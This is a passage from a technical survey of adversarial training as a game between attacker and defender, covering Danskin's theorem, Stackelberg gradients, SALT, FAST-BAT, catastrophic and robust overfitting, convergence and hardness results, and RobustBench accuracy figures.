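Treating the perturbations as fixed looks like a mistake, since the attacker will respond to the new θ. A theorem that Danskin proved in the 1960s explains why it can work. Let φ(θ) be the loss under the worst permitted perturbation, and let S\*(θ) be the set of perturbations that reach it. Suppose that the norm ball is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists and varies continuously. If θ moves in a direction γ, then φ changes at the rate

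$$\varphi'(\theta;\gamma)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)}\ \gamma\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta).$$

If there is only one worst perturbation δ\*, the gradient of φ is the gradient of L at δ\*, so the defender can hold the attack fixed while she computes her step.

The linear classifier from the previous section illustrates this. Its weights are (2, −1, 0.5), and the worst ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.2 moves the input to (0.1, 0.4, 0.2), which gives a score of −0.10. If the defender raises the first weight to 2.1, the attacker's best perturbation does not change, so the score is −0.09 both before and after he responds. If she instead changes the second weight from −1 to 0.2, the old attack gives a score of 0.38. But the weight has changed sign, so the attacker now lowers the second coordinate instead of raising it, and the score is only 0.30. The theorem covers small changes in θ but gives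 no bound on how small they must be.

### When several attacks are equally good

Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary, that the gradient at a worst perturbation gives the defender a direction that lowers the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved it with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). The loss is θδ, where the defender chooses the number θ and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0 the loss is zero whatever the attacker does, so every perturbation is a best response. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the defender lowers θ, say to −0.1. The attacker then switches to δ = −1 and the loss rises to 0.1. A smaller step would also raise the loss, because the robust loss is |θ|.

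In that example the defender was already at the optimum, but the same thing can happen when she still has a good move. Suppose she has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and the attacker has two perturbations, A with loss 1 + θ₁ + 2θ₂ and B with loss 1 + θ₁ − 2θ₂. At (0, 0), both give a loss of 1.

| Parameters | Loss under A | Loss under B | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
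| (−0.1, −0.2), a step against A alone | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| (−0.1, 0), a step against both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training against A alone makes the network more vulnerable to B. Danskin's theorem takes the maximum over all the worst perturbations, so the defender should look for a direction that lowers the loss under every one of them. Latorre and colleagues propose a method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), that does this with a finite set of attacks. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi computes the gradient for each attack and then finds the best weighted combination. Here the gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and equal weights give (1, 0), which leads to the last row of the table.

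Near-ties are common, though exact ties may be rare. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, although the perturbations were far apart and almost at right angles to one another. Cevher, who co-authored both the DDi paper and the one by Robey and colleagues, shows a similar pattern in his lecture slides. A near-tie still has a single worst perturbation, so the ordinary gradient is correct, but only for very small steps. If B had started at 0.99 in the example, a step against A would lower the robust loss only if it were shorter than about a thirtieth of the step in the table.

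On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. But they also found that PGD training still did better on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU units, both very common, and they say current theory can't explain why. The counterexample therefore removes a guarantee for PGD training, the usual method, but doesn't show that it works badly.

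The theorem does not apply in the form above to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and so put kinks in the loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version for such networks, but it still requires at least one optimal attack. With a worse attack, the gradient can be zero, which stops training. In the game with loss θδ, for example, an attacker stuck at δ = 0 gives the defender a gradient of zero at θ = 1, although the defender could lower the robust loss by reducing θ. PGD doesn't guarantee an optimal attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply to PGD training, and justifies the method by its results.

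### A gradient that anticipates the response

Let δ(θ) be the perturbation that the attacker actually chooses against θ, whether or not it is the worst one. The defender's loss is then L(θ, δ(θ)), and by the chain rule its gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\delta}.$$

The direct term, ∂L/∂θ, is the effect of changing the network while the attack stays the same. The interaction term is the effect of the attacker's response. Zuo, Liang and colleagues call the sum the Stackelberg gradient in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (2021). Mądry and colleagues' procedure uses only the direct term.

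In a zero-sum game, the interaction term vanishes if the attacker's response is exact and changes smoothly with θ. If his best perturbation lies inside the norm ball, ∂L/∂δ is zero. If it lies on the boundary, the loss may still increase outside the ball, but he can't move there. Under ℓ∞, a pixel at its limit stays there when θ changes slightly, and the loss has zero gradient in the remaining pixels. Under ℓ2, the perturbation can move along the surface of the ball, but the gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so this has no first-order effect on the loss.

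An attacker who stops early could have increased the loss further. Suppose the loss is ½θ² + θδ − δ² at θ = 1, where the perturbation δ is between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is δ = θ/2, which is 0.5 here. The table compares it with the perturbations reached by an attacker who starts at δ = 0 and takes gradient steps of size 0.25.

| Attack | δ | Direct term | Interaction term | Stackelberg gradient |
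|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.250 | 1.250 | 0.125 | 1.375 |
| 2 steps | 0.375 | 1.375 | 0.094 | 1.469 |
| 5 steps | 0.484 | 1.484 | 0.015 | 1.500 |
| Exact | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0 | 1.500 |

The interaction term shrinks as the attack improves. In this example, the term also brings the gradient of a short attack closer to the true value of 1.5, but it does not always do so. The Stackelberg gradient against a one-step attacker gives the defender a way to lower her loss against that attacker. She may lower it by misdirecting his single step, which leaves the network vulnerable to attackers who take more steps.

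If the players have different objectives, the interaction term can matter even when the attack is exact. In the least-squares game described earlier, the attacker wants a prediction of 0 and the true value is 1. With weights (1, 1) and γ = 0.5, he moves the input from (½, ½) to (0.1, 0.1), and the prediction is 0.2. If the defender treats that input as fixed, she expects weights of (1.1, 1.1) to raise the prediction to 0.22. But the attacker then moves the input further, and the prediction falls to 0.188. Attack-then-update training would keep raising the weights and making her worse off, although her best commitment is (½, ½). The solvers for that game avoid this by substituting a formula for the attacker's response before optimising.

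### Two ways to compute the interaction term

For a deep network the defender has no such formula, so she has to find dδ/dθ in another way. One option is unrolling, which treats each step of the attack as a function of θ and differentiates through all of them. If step k adds Δ to the perturbation, then

$$\frac{d\delta^{k}}{d\theta}=\frac{d\delta^{k-1}}{d\theta}+\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\delta}\,\frac{d\delta^{k-1}}{d\theta}.$$

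In the example, the first step gives δ = 0.25θ, whose derivative with respect to θ is 0.25. The second step adds 0.25(θ − 2δ), so the derivative becomes 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375.

Since Δ already contains a gradient, its derivatives are second derivatives of the loss. Computing them all would be infeasible for a large network, but the defender only needs their product with a vector, which she can estimate by comparing gradients at two nearby points. According to Zuo and colleagues, this takes two backward passes and a small amount of extra computation proportional to the input size. The total computation grows with the number of attack steps, and so does the memory if the software stores every step.

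The other option, implicit differentiation, ignores the steps and uses the condition that the final perturbation satisfies. If the attacker maximises A(θ, δ) and his best response lies inside the ball, then ∂A/∂δ = 0 there. This must stay true as θ changes, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}=-\left(\frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial\delta^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 A}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}.$$

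In the example, the second derivatives are −2 and 1, so the result is 0.5, which agrees with δ = θ/2. Fiez and colleagues based a learning rule for Stackelberg games on this idea in 2020. The computation it requires does not depend on how many steps the attack took, but the defender has to solve a linear system with one unknown per input coordinate, so 3,072 unknowns for a CIFAR-10 image.

Implicit differentiation is valid only if the attacker has reached a best response, but in a zero-sum game the interaction term is zero at a best response. Implicit differentiation is therefore worth the extra computation only if the players' objectives differ or the attacker solves a simplified problem. Unrolling also works when the attack stops before reaching a best response.

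### SALT

Zuo and colleagues used unrolling in SALT, a method for training language models. Words can't change by a small amount, so the attacker perturbs their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. He tries to maximise the difference between the model's predictions on the original and perturbed text. The defender minimises her ordinary loss on clean text plus a multiple of that difference. The attacker takes only one step in the translation experiments and two in the language-understanding experiments, so the interaction term does not vanish.

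The table compares SALT on each task with the best other adversarial method and with models trained without an attacker. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation. GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks, and the GLUE scores here are development-set averages for BERT-base, a pretrained language model.

| Task | No attacker | Best other method | SALT |
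|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese (BLEU) | 30.3 | 31.6 | 32.8 |
| German–English (BLEU) | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French–English (BLEU) | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English–German (BLEU) | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| GLUE average | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

These scores all measure performance on clean text, which Zuo and colleagues set out to improve. They kept the number of attack steps small so that the attacker would not become too strong. Their one robustness test used Adversarial NLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool language models. SALT reached 49.3% on the development set, compared with 47.8% for SMART, an earlier adversarial method, and 46.8% for plain BERT. These examples don't come from a norm ball, so the test does not show how SALT would perform against PGD.

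Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains to SALT making the defender the leader, whereas ordinary adversarial training gives neither player priority. But against an exact best response, ordinary training already follows the leader's gradient wherever Danskin's theorem gives one. SALT adds information about how an attack of only a few steps will change as the model's parameters change.

That information may well help. On German–English, SMART's score kept falling as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.5, while SALT's stayed steady. SALT also fitted its training data better on the two tasks where Zuo and colleagues compared the losses. However, SMART also uses a special optimisation method for fine-tuning, so running SALT with only the interaction term removed would have been a cleaner test.

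### One-step training and its collapse

Researchers who wanted robust image classifiers worried more about the amount of computation. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2019 project that used 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter cut the attack to a single PGD step of about 1.25ε from a random starting point, so an update takes about two forward and backward passes instead of eleven.

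One-step training can collapse without warning, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. In CIFAR-10 results from Robey and colleagues, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 42.64% at the best checkpoint to 1.49% at the last. Robust overfitting with ten-step training was far less severe, lowering accuracy by only a few points in the same experiments.

A single large step can overshoot when the loss curves inside the ball, and the network can learn to exploit this. If the network misclassifies an image only at perturbations partway to the edge, the one-step attack misses them and the defender's training loss is low, but PGD with smaller steps can still find them.

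Andriushchenko and Flammarion connected the collapse to this curvature in 2020. They measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear across the ball. Zhang and colleagues note that a sharp drop in alignment always accompanies the collapse. To prevent the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalised low alignment during training.

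Zhang and colleagues show that the interaction term does not appear in one-step training because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. A sign stays the same under almost every small change in θ, so dδ/dθ is zero. When a sign does flip, the pixel can jump across much of its range, but the defender cannot tell from the derivative that her update is about to cause this change in the attack.

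### A bilevel version of fast training

Zhang and colleagues' own method, FAST-BAT, drops the sign and uses the gradient itself:

$$\delta(\theta)=\mathrm{Proj}\Big(z+\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\delta L(\theta,z)\Big)$$

Here z is the starting perturbation and 1/λ is the step size. The formula gives the exact solution of a simplified attack, in which the attacker maximises a linear approximation of the loss minus a penalty on the squared distance from z. The attack now changes smoothly with θ except where a pixel reaches or leaves its limit, and the interaction term is no longer zero.

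The usual formula for implicit differentiation assumes that the best response lies inside the ball. Zhang and colleagues extend it with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the optimum of a problem with constraints. In the extended formula, a pixel at its limit contributes nothing to the interaction term, and any other pixel moves by 1/λ times the change in its gradient. If the limits are ±8 and the step takes two pixels to 5 and 11, the projection leaves them at 5 and 8, so only the first pixel contributes to the interaction term.

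The simple result requires setting the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels to zero. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because ReLU networks are close to piecewise linear. When they included the second derivatives, accuracy under PGD rose only from 48.83% to 49.13%, while training took about a third longer.

The table gives each method's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. Each run trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and kept the most robust checkpoint. Training and testing used the same budget.

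| Method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 82.39 | 41.87 | 44.15 | 12.49 | 23.1 |
| One-step with alignment penalty | 79.71 | 43.24 | 58.29 | 17.97 | 75.3 |
| Two-step PGD | 81.97 | 41.73 | 68.04 | 15.40 | not given |
| FAST-BAT | 79.97 | 45.19 | 68.16 | 18.79 | 61.4 |

FAST-BAT is the most robust method at both budgets, and its gradient alignment stays high without a penalty. At 16/255 it also avoids the large loss of clean accuracy seen in both one-step methods. On a wider network at that budget, FAST-BAT is more accurate than two-step training under PGD (25.63% against 23.61%) but less accurate on clean inputs (68.12% against 72.11%).

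It is less clear how much of this comes from anticipating the attacker. Zhang and colleagues give the interaction term its own learning rate, and with their settings for 8/255, the term gets about one two-hundredth of the weight that the chain rule would give it. They report that a well-chosen weight helps prevent the collapse. But two-step PGD training, which has no interaction term, also avoided the collapse in their experiments, so a slightly better attack is enough to prevent it.

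FAST-BAT also takes 2.7 times as long as one-step training. By a rough count of passes through the network, PGD training with about four steps would take the same time, so it would be a fairer comparison than PGD with two. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) later applied the bilevel approach to the same collapse.

### Stackelberg training in 2025 and 2026

Newer work on Stackelberg training mostly concerns other problems, but two papers offer general ways to compute the leader's gradient. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) adds a smoothing term to the follower's problem so that the follower's response always has a derivative. Each leader step then requires solving the follower's problem and one linear system. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) avoids second derivatives by comparing the gradients of the followers'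 objectives at their true best response and at a response shifted slightly in the leader's favour.

Other methods omit the interaction term. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it for two parts of a reinforcement-learning agent, then drops it because it is hard to compute. The leader learns more slowly than the follower and treats the follower's latest state as fixed. This resembles the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, except that the follower keeps what it has learned between updates, while PGD restarts on every batch.

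Researchers have also applied the leader–follower idea to aligning language models with human preferences. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), the follower model sees the leader's answer to a prompt before giving its own, and the two learn by gradient steps in opposite directions. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), a leader chooses instructions and several models learn from them in alternating updates. The paper describes its equilibrium as a point where neither side can improve given the other's current behaviour, which is a Nash equilibrium rather than a Stackelberg one.

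None of these five methods is a defence against norm-bounded perturbations, so good results on their own tasks are not evidence that they would make a classifier robust. Testing whether anticipating the attacker helps would require training the same network with and without the interaction term, allowing both versions the same computing time, and evaluating them with AutoAttack. The FAST-BAT and SALT comparisons described above do not isolate the term this way.

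## Does adversarial training reach an equilibrium?

Gao and colleagues proved that the robustness game has an equilibrium, but not that adversarial training will find it. The attacker and defender take turns during training, and they can cycle through the same strategies without settling on an equilibrium. This can happen even with a linear classifier, where a formula gives the attacker's best response exactly.

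### A linear game that never settles

Balcan and colleagues study a classifier that predicts a label of +1 or −1 from the sign of w·x. The defender minimises the hinge loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², a penalty on large weights, and the attacker can change each feature by at most ε (an ℓ∞ bound). Within each class the features are independent, and feature i has mean μᵢ in the positive class and −μᵢ in the negative. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if |μᵢ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then move its mean to zero or beyond.

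In each round, the attacker finds the worst perturbation of every input for the current weights. The defender then retrains to find the best weights for the perturbed inputs. Suppose the only feature equals 0.1 for every positive input and −0.1 for every negative input, with ε = 0.2 and λ = 1. If the attack moves the positive inputs to m, the defender minimises 1 − wm + ½w², so her new weight is m.

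| Round | Weight before the attack | Positive inputs after the attack | Retrained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In round 1, the attacker pushes the positive inputs below zero, and the defender learns to give the feature a negative weight. The attacker must then push the other way, which moves the positive inputs to 0.3 and makes the feature look three times as informative as it is. The defender gives it a large positive weight, and the cycle repeats.

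Once the attacker has responded, the defender's loss is 1.035 at a weight of −0.1 and 1.075 at a weight of 0.3. A weight of zero would give her a lower loss of 1, because perturbing a feature that the classifier ignores has no effect.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature can never keep the same sign for two rounds in a row. This alone does not rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink to zero as they alternate. Their non-convergence theorem therefore describes data on which the defender always wants to use the non-robust features. One robust feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. There are also d non-robust features, each with a variance of at most σ², where σ is at least 1. If ε is more than twice the mean of every non-robust feature, the weights never converge when

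$$p<1-\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma}{\|\mu\|_2}+\frac{\lambda}{2\|\mu\|_2^2}\right)-\frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}},$$

where μ is the list of non-robust means. The condition holds when λ is large and there are enough non-robust features. For example, with σ = 1, λ = 25 and 10,000 non-robust features with a mean of 0.1, ‖μ‖₂ is 10 and p must be below about 0.746. A robust feature that is right 70% of the time is then less useful than the weak features combined, so the defender keeps returning to them.

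The theorem guarantees that the weights keep moving, but not that they move far. In this example, with ε = 0.25, it guarantees only that the non-robust features hold about 0.05% of the total squared weight.

### The equilibrium that training misses

The same game has a Nash equilibrium. The attacker moves each robust feature by the full ε, but moves each non-robust feature only until its mean is zero, a shift of 0.1 in the single-feature example. The defender then has no use for the non-robust features and gives them zero weight, so the attacker gains nothing by pushing them further. Balcan and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of this game has the same classifier. In a zero-sum game, that classifier is also the leader's best commitment, so the defender loses nothing by moving first.

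The defender can find it by putting the formula for the worst attack into her loss before she minimises:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

Balcan and colleagues call this optimal adversarial training (OAT). In the single-feature example, the loss becomes 1 + 0.1w + ½w² for a positive weight and 1 + 0.3|w| + ½w² for a negative one. Both expressions are lowest at w = 0, so the defender chooses a weight of zero and has no reason to change it.

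They compared OAT with alternating training on synthetic data with about 2,000 non-robust features, each with a mean of 0.01, and ε = 0.02. The robust feature was right 70% of the time. Alternating training had 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while OAT had 70% on both. These settings do not satisfy the theorem's condition, because the condition's right-hand side is far below zero when λ = 0.01. The experiment therefore suggests that alternating training can fail in more cases than the theorem covers.

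They also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the MNIST digits 0 and 1, with a perturbation budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps on the weights after each attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% with OAT and 20% with alternating training. The weights changed almost three times as much per round under alternating training as under OAT. At a budget of 96/255, robust accuracy was about 50% with OAT and 0% with alternating training.

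### Full responses and small steps

Deep networks are trained differently. In the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker computes new perturbations after each gradient step the defender takes, so the defender never fully adapts to an old attack. Balcan and colleagues also tested this case on MNIST and found that alternating training and OAT had similar robust accuracy when the defender took one gradient step per attack. The accuracy of alternating training fell by about 10 points with two steps per attack and by almost 20 with three.

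Danskin's theorem explains the one-step result, which they call surprising. As long as no weight is zero, the gradient against the fixed worst attack equals the gradient of the OAT loss, so both methods take the same first step. The methods differ only when the defender takes further steps against perturbations that are no longer the worst case.

In the single-feature example, smaller steps keep the defender's weight closer to zero. If her weight starts at 0.1 and she takes one gradient step of size 0.1 per attack, it falls to 0.08, then 0.062, and soon stays between −0.01 and 0.03. With steps a tenth as large, the weight still cycles, but it stays ten times closer to zero, so the cycle is harmless.

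The non-convergence theorem is therefore a reason to avoid training for long on stored perturbations, but it is not evidence that ordinary adversarial training cycles. The theorem also assumes that the attacker finds the exact worst-case perturbation. With a deep network, the attacker can only search for it, so the two gradients are no longer certain to agree.

### Robust overfitting

Deep networks have a different problem, robust overfitting. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the defender's steps, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust training loss kept falling.

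They found the same pattern on four data sets and with two norms. The table gives robust test error in percent. The ℓ∞ budget was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other data sets, and the ℓ2 budget was 76/255 for ImageNet and 128/255 for the others.

| Data set | ℓ∞, lowest | ℓ∞, final | ℓ2, lowest | ℓ2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0 | 45.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
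| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 63.0 | 94.8 |

The lowest errors are biased slightly downward because Rice and colleagues selected them using the test images, but this bias is too small to explain the gaps.

Stopping early recovers the loss. It also accounts for much of the field's apparent progress over PGD training. TRADES, a method that balances clean and robust error, had reported a robust error of 43.4%, but that figure came from an early checkpoint, and PGD training stopped early did just as well. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually or changing the size of the network did not help. No other remedy they tried on its own was clearly better than early stopping, though extra unlabelled data gave some erratic gains.

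Robust overfitting can occur even as training approaches an equilibrium. The defender plays against perturbations of a finite set of training images, and the falling training loss suggests that she is getting better at that game. A network could solve this game exactly and still do badly on new images, so reaching the equilibrium may not be desirable.

### An imbalance between the players

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's objective. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) look instead at the relative strength of the attacker and defender. The defender starts to memorise the perturbations only when the learning rate drops and it can fit finer details. Until then, robust accuracy stays roughly level.

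Suppose the attacker adds a faint cat-like pattern to a training picture of a dog so that the network sees a cat. After the drop, the network memorises the picture as a dog, and so learns to associate the cat-like pattern with dogs. A test picture of a cat may already contain such a pattern. The attacker can now strengthen it to get the answer "dog", which is easier than adding a pattern from another class.

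Several experiments support parts of this account:

- Without a drop in the learning rate, robust overfitting did not appear by the end of training. It began soon after the drop whenever Wang and colleagues made one, and larger drops made it worse.
- They collected perturbed training images that had fooled the network early on. Later networks classified under 25% of them correctly if the learning rate had stayed the same, but most of them if it had dropped.
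- After the drop, pairs of classes that the network had confused in one direction during training became more likely to be confused in the other direction at test time, as the dog and cat example predicts.

The learning-rate experiments are good evidence about what triggers robust overfitting, because they change one setting at a time. The evidence for the swapped patterns is less direct. Wang and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget used in training and found that robust overfitting was worst at about 10/255 and milder on either side. They explain that a weak attacker adds few harmful patterns and a very strong one adds patterns that are too hard to memorise. This fits the results but does not predict where the peak should lie. Their "balance" is also looser than an equilibrium, because robust accuracy can stay level while either player still has a better move.

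Their remedy, ReBAT, weakens the defender after the learning-rate drop, partly by making the drop smaller. It also keeps a running average of the network's past parameters and adds a loss term that penalises the current network when its predictions differ from those of the averaged network. A second version, ReBAT++, also gives the attacker a larger budget after the drop. The table shows accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 8/255.

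| Method | Clean, last checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.67 | 47.51 | 42.31 |
| PGD training with parameter averaging | 84.94 | 49.89 | 43.83 |
| ReBAT | 81.91 | 51.13 | 51.22 |
| ReBAT++ | 78.85 | 51.49 | 51.39 |

ReBAT nearly eliminates robust overfitting here, and its robust accuracy at the best checkpoint is 3.62 points higher than that of PGD training. Parameter averaging alone accounts for 2.38 of those points but does little to prevent the later decline. On CIFAR-100, ReBAT's robust accuracy at the last checkpoint was 27.29%, compared with 19.80% for PGD training. On a wider CIFAR-10 network, ReBAT led the best competing method without extra data augmentation by only 0.13 points at the best checkpoint. The defender also loses some clean accuracy, especially with ReBAT++.

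### What could training converge to?

Finding the defender's best commitment is NP-hard in general, so a defender with a deep network can hope only for a local optimum. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that the usual definition of one, local Nash equilibrium, ignores the order of moves. It requires that neither player can gain by a small move while the other stays put. Such a point may not exist. For example, if the defender chooses x to minimize the loss sin(x + y) and the attacker chooses y to maximize it, one of them can always gain by a small change.

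Their alternative, a local minimax point, lets the attacker respond. His move y\* must be the best one nearby, and any small change by the defender must leave her no better off once he has made a small adjustment. Formally, for every small enough distance r, and for all x and y within r of x\* and y\*,

$$f(x^*,y)\;\le\; f(x^*,y^*)\;\le\;\max_{\|y'-y^*\|\le h(r)} f(x,y'),$$

where h(r) shrinks to zero as r does.

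Jin and colleagues give the example f = −x² + 5xy − y² at the point (0, 0), where the loss is 0. If the attacker stayed at y = 0, the defender could lower the loss to −0.01 by moving to x = 0.1. But the attacker would then move to y = 0.25, raising the loss to about 0.05. The point is therefore a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium.

Whether gradient steps find this point, (0, 0), depends on the players' relative step sizes. If both players start nearby and take small steps of the same size, they slowly spiral outwards. If the attacker's steps are ten times as large as the defender's, but still small, they spiral in to the point. Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, for an idealised attacker who moves far faster than the defender, the points where the procedure can stably settle are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases.

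This is an argument for giving the attacker several steps per defender update, as PGD training does. In the MNIST experiment of Balcan and colleagues, the defender took several steps per attack, and robustness fell. But the theorem describes only where training can settle and does not guarantee that it will. It also matches PGD training only loosely, since PGD starts afresh on every batch while the theorem's attacker continues from its last position.

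### The difficulty of finding a stable point

In ordinary training, each small enough gradient descent step lowers the loss, so the network cannot return to where it was. In a min–max game, no single quantity has to keep falling, because one player's progress undoes the other's. Complexity theorists have shown that this difference makes the problem much harder.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) studies points where neither player can gain more than a small tolerance by moving a short distance while the other stays put. If the distance is short enough, such a point always exists for a smooth loss. Finding one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. The paper also proves that any method that uses only the loss's values and gradients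 can need exponentially many evaluations. Minimisation is far easier, because gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of evaluations proportional to the inverse of the tolerance.

Their proof does not cover adversarial training, because it restricts the players jointly, so that one player's permitted moves depend on the other's choice. In the robustness game, the norm ball is the same whatever θ the defender picks. Joint restrictions can make even simple games hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness under such restrictions for a loss that is linear in each player's move when the other's is fixed.

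Work from 2026 closes the gap. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) proved that the problem stays PPAD-hard when each player has a separate set of moves. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) showed that the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. This result holds even if PPAD problems are easy and the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (October 2026) extends a weaker form of hardness to two-dimensional problems.

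These theorems rule out a gradient method that converges quickly in every smooth min–max game. They do not show that any particular network is hard to train, because the proofs use losses built to encode hard problems. According to Bernasconi and Castiglioni, many algorithms converge at polynomial rates if the attacker's problem is concave, which ensures that any local maximum is also a global one. For a smooth loss, a large enough penalty on the squared size of the perturbation would make the attacker's problem concave, but using this penalty instead of a norm bound would change the game. Without concavity, they report, the known results either hold only near a solution or need some other special structure.

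The hardness results also concern stable points, but the defender needs only her best commitment, which may not be stable. Daskalakis and colleagues give the example of the loss (x − y)², where the defender chooses x and the attacker chooses y, both between 0 and 1. The defender's best commitment is x = 0.5, which limits her loss to 0.25. But this commitment is not stable, because once the attacker chooses y = 1, she could reduce her loss by increasing x.

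If the defender trained against a perfect attacker, she could ignore the attacker's moves and minimise the robust loss. Jin and colleagues show that she could then find an approximate local solution efficiently, and that a nearly perfect attacker would be enough. For a deep network, the hard part then becomes finding the worst perturbation, and PGD gives the defender no way to tell how close it has come.

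## How much robustness has been measured, and how much proved?

The defender can bound her network's robust accuracy from both sides without knowing the worst perturbations. Suppose her attacks fool the network on 40 of 100 test images. Its robust accuracy on the 100 images is then at most 60%. She also runs a verifier, a program that searches for a proof that no permitted perturbation causes an error. If it finds a proof for 35 images, robust accuracy is at least 35%. For each of the other 25 images, either the attacks missed an error or the network is robust and the verifier could not prove it.

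Certified accuracy is the share of images with a proof. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that a network's certified accuracy cannot exceed its accuracy under attack. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what even an exact verifier could prove.

Better attacks lower the upper bound. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a small demonstration in *RobustBench*, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and an adversarially trained network. The network classified 92% of the images correctly without an attack, 58% under PGD, and 52% after two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

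### The leaderboard

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Croce and colleagues test each network with AutoAttack, and if someone finds a stronger attack, they list the lower accuracy. They generally accept only networks that have useful gradients, give the same answer every time and run no optimisation while predicting, because defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network more robust. The rules exclude the random mixtures discussed earlier.

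The table shows the leading network in each category, with accuracies in percent.

| Data set and budget | Network | Parameters | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | over 316 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 95.54 | 84.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | about 200 million | 78.62 | 59.68 |

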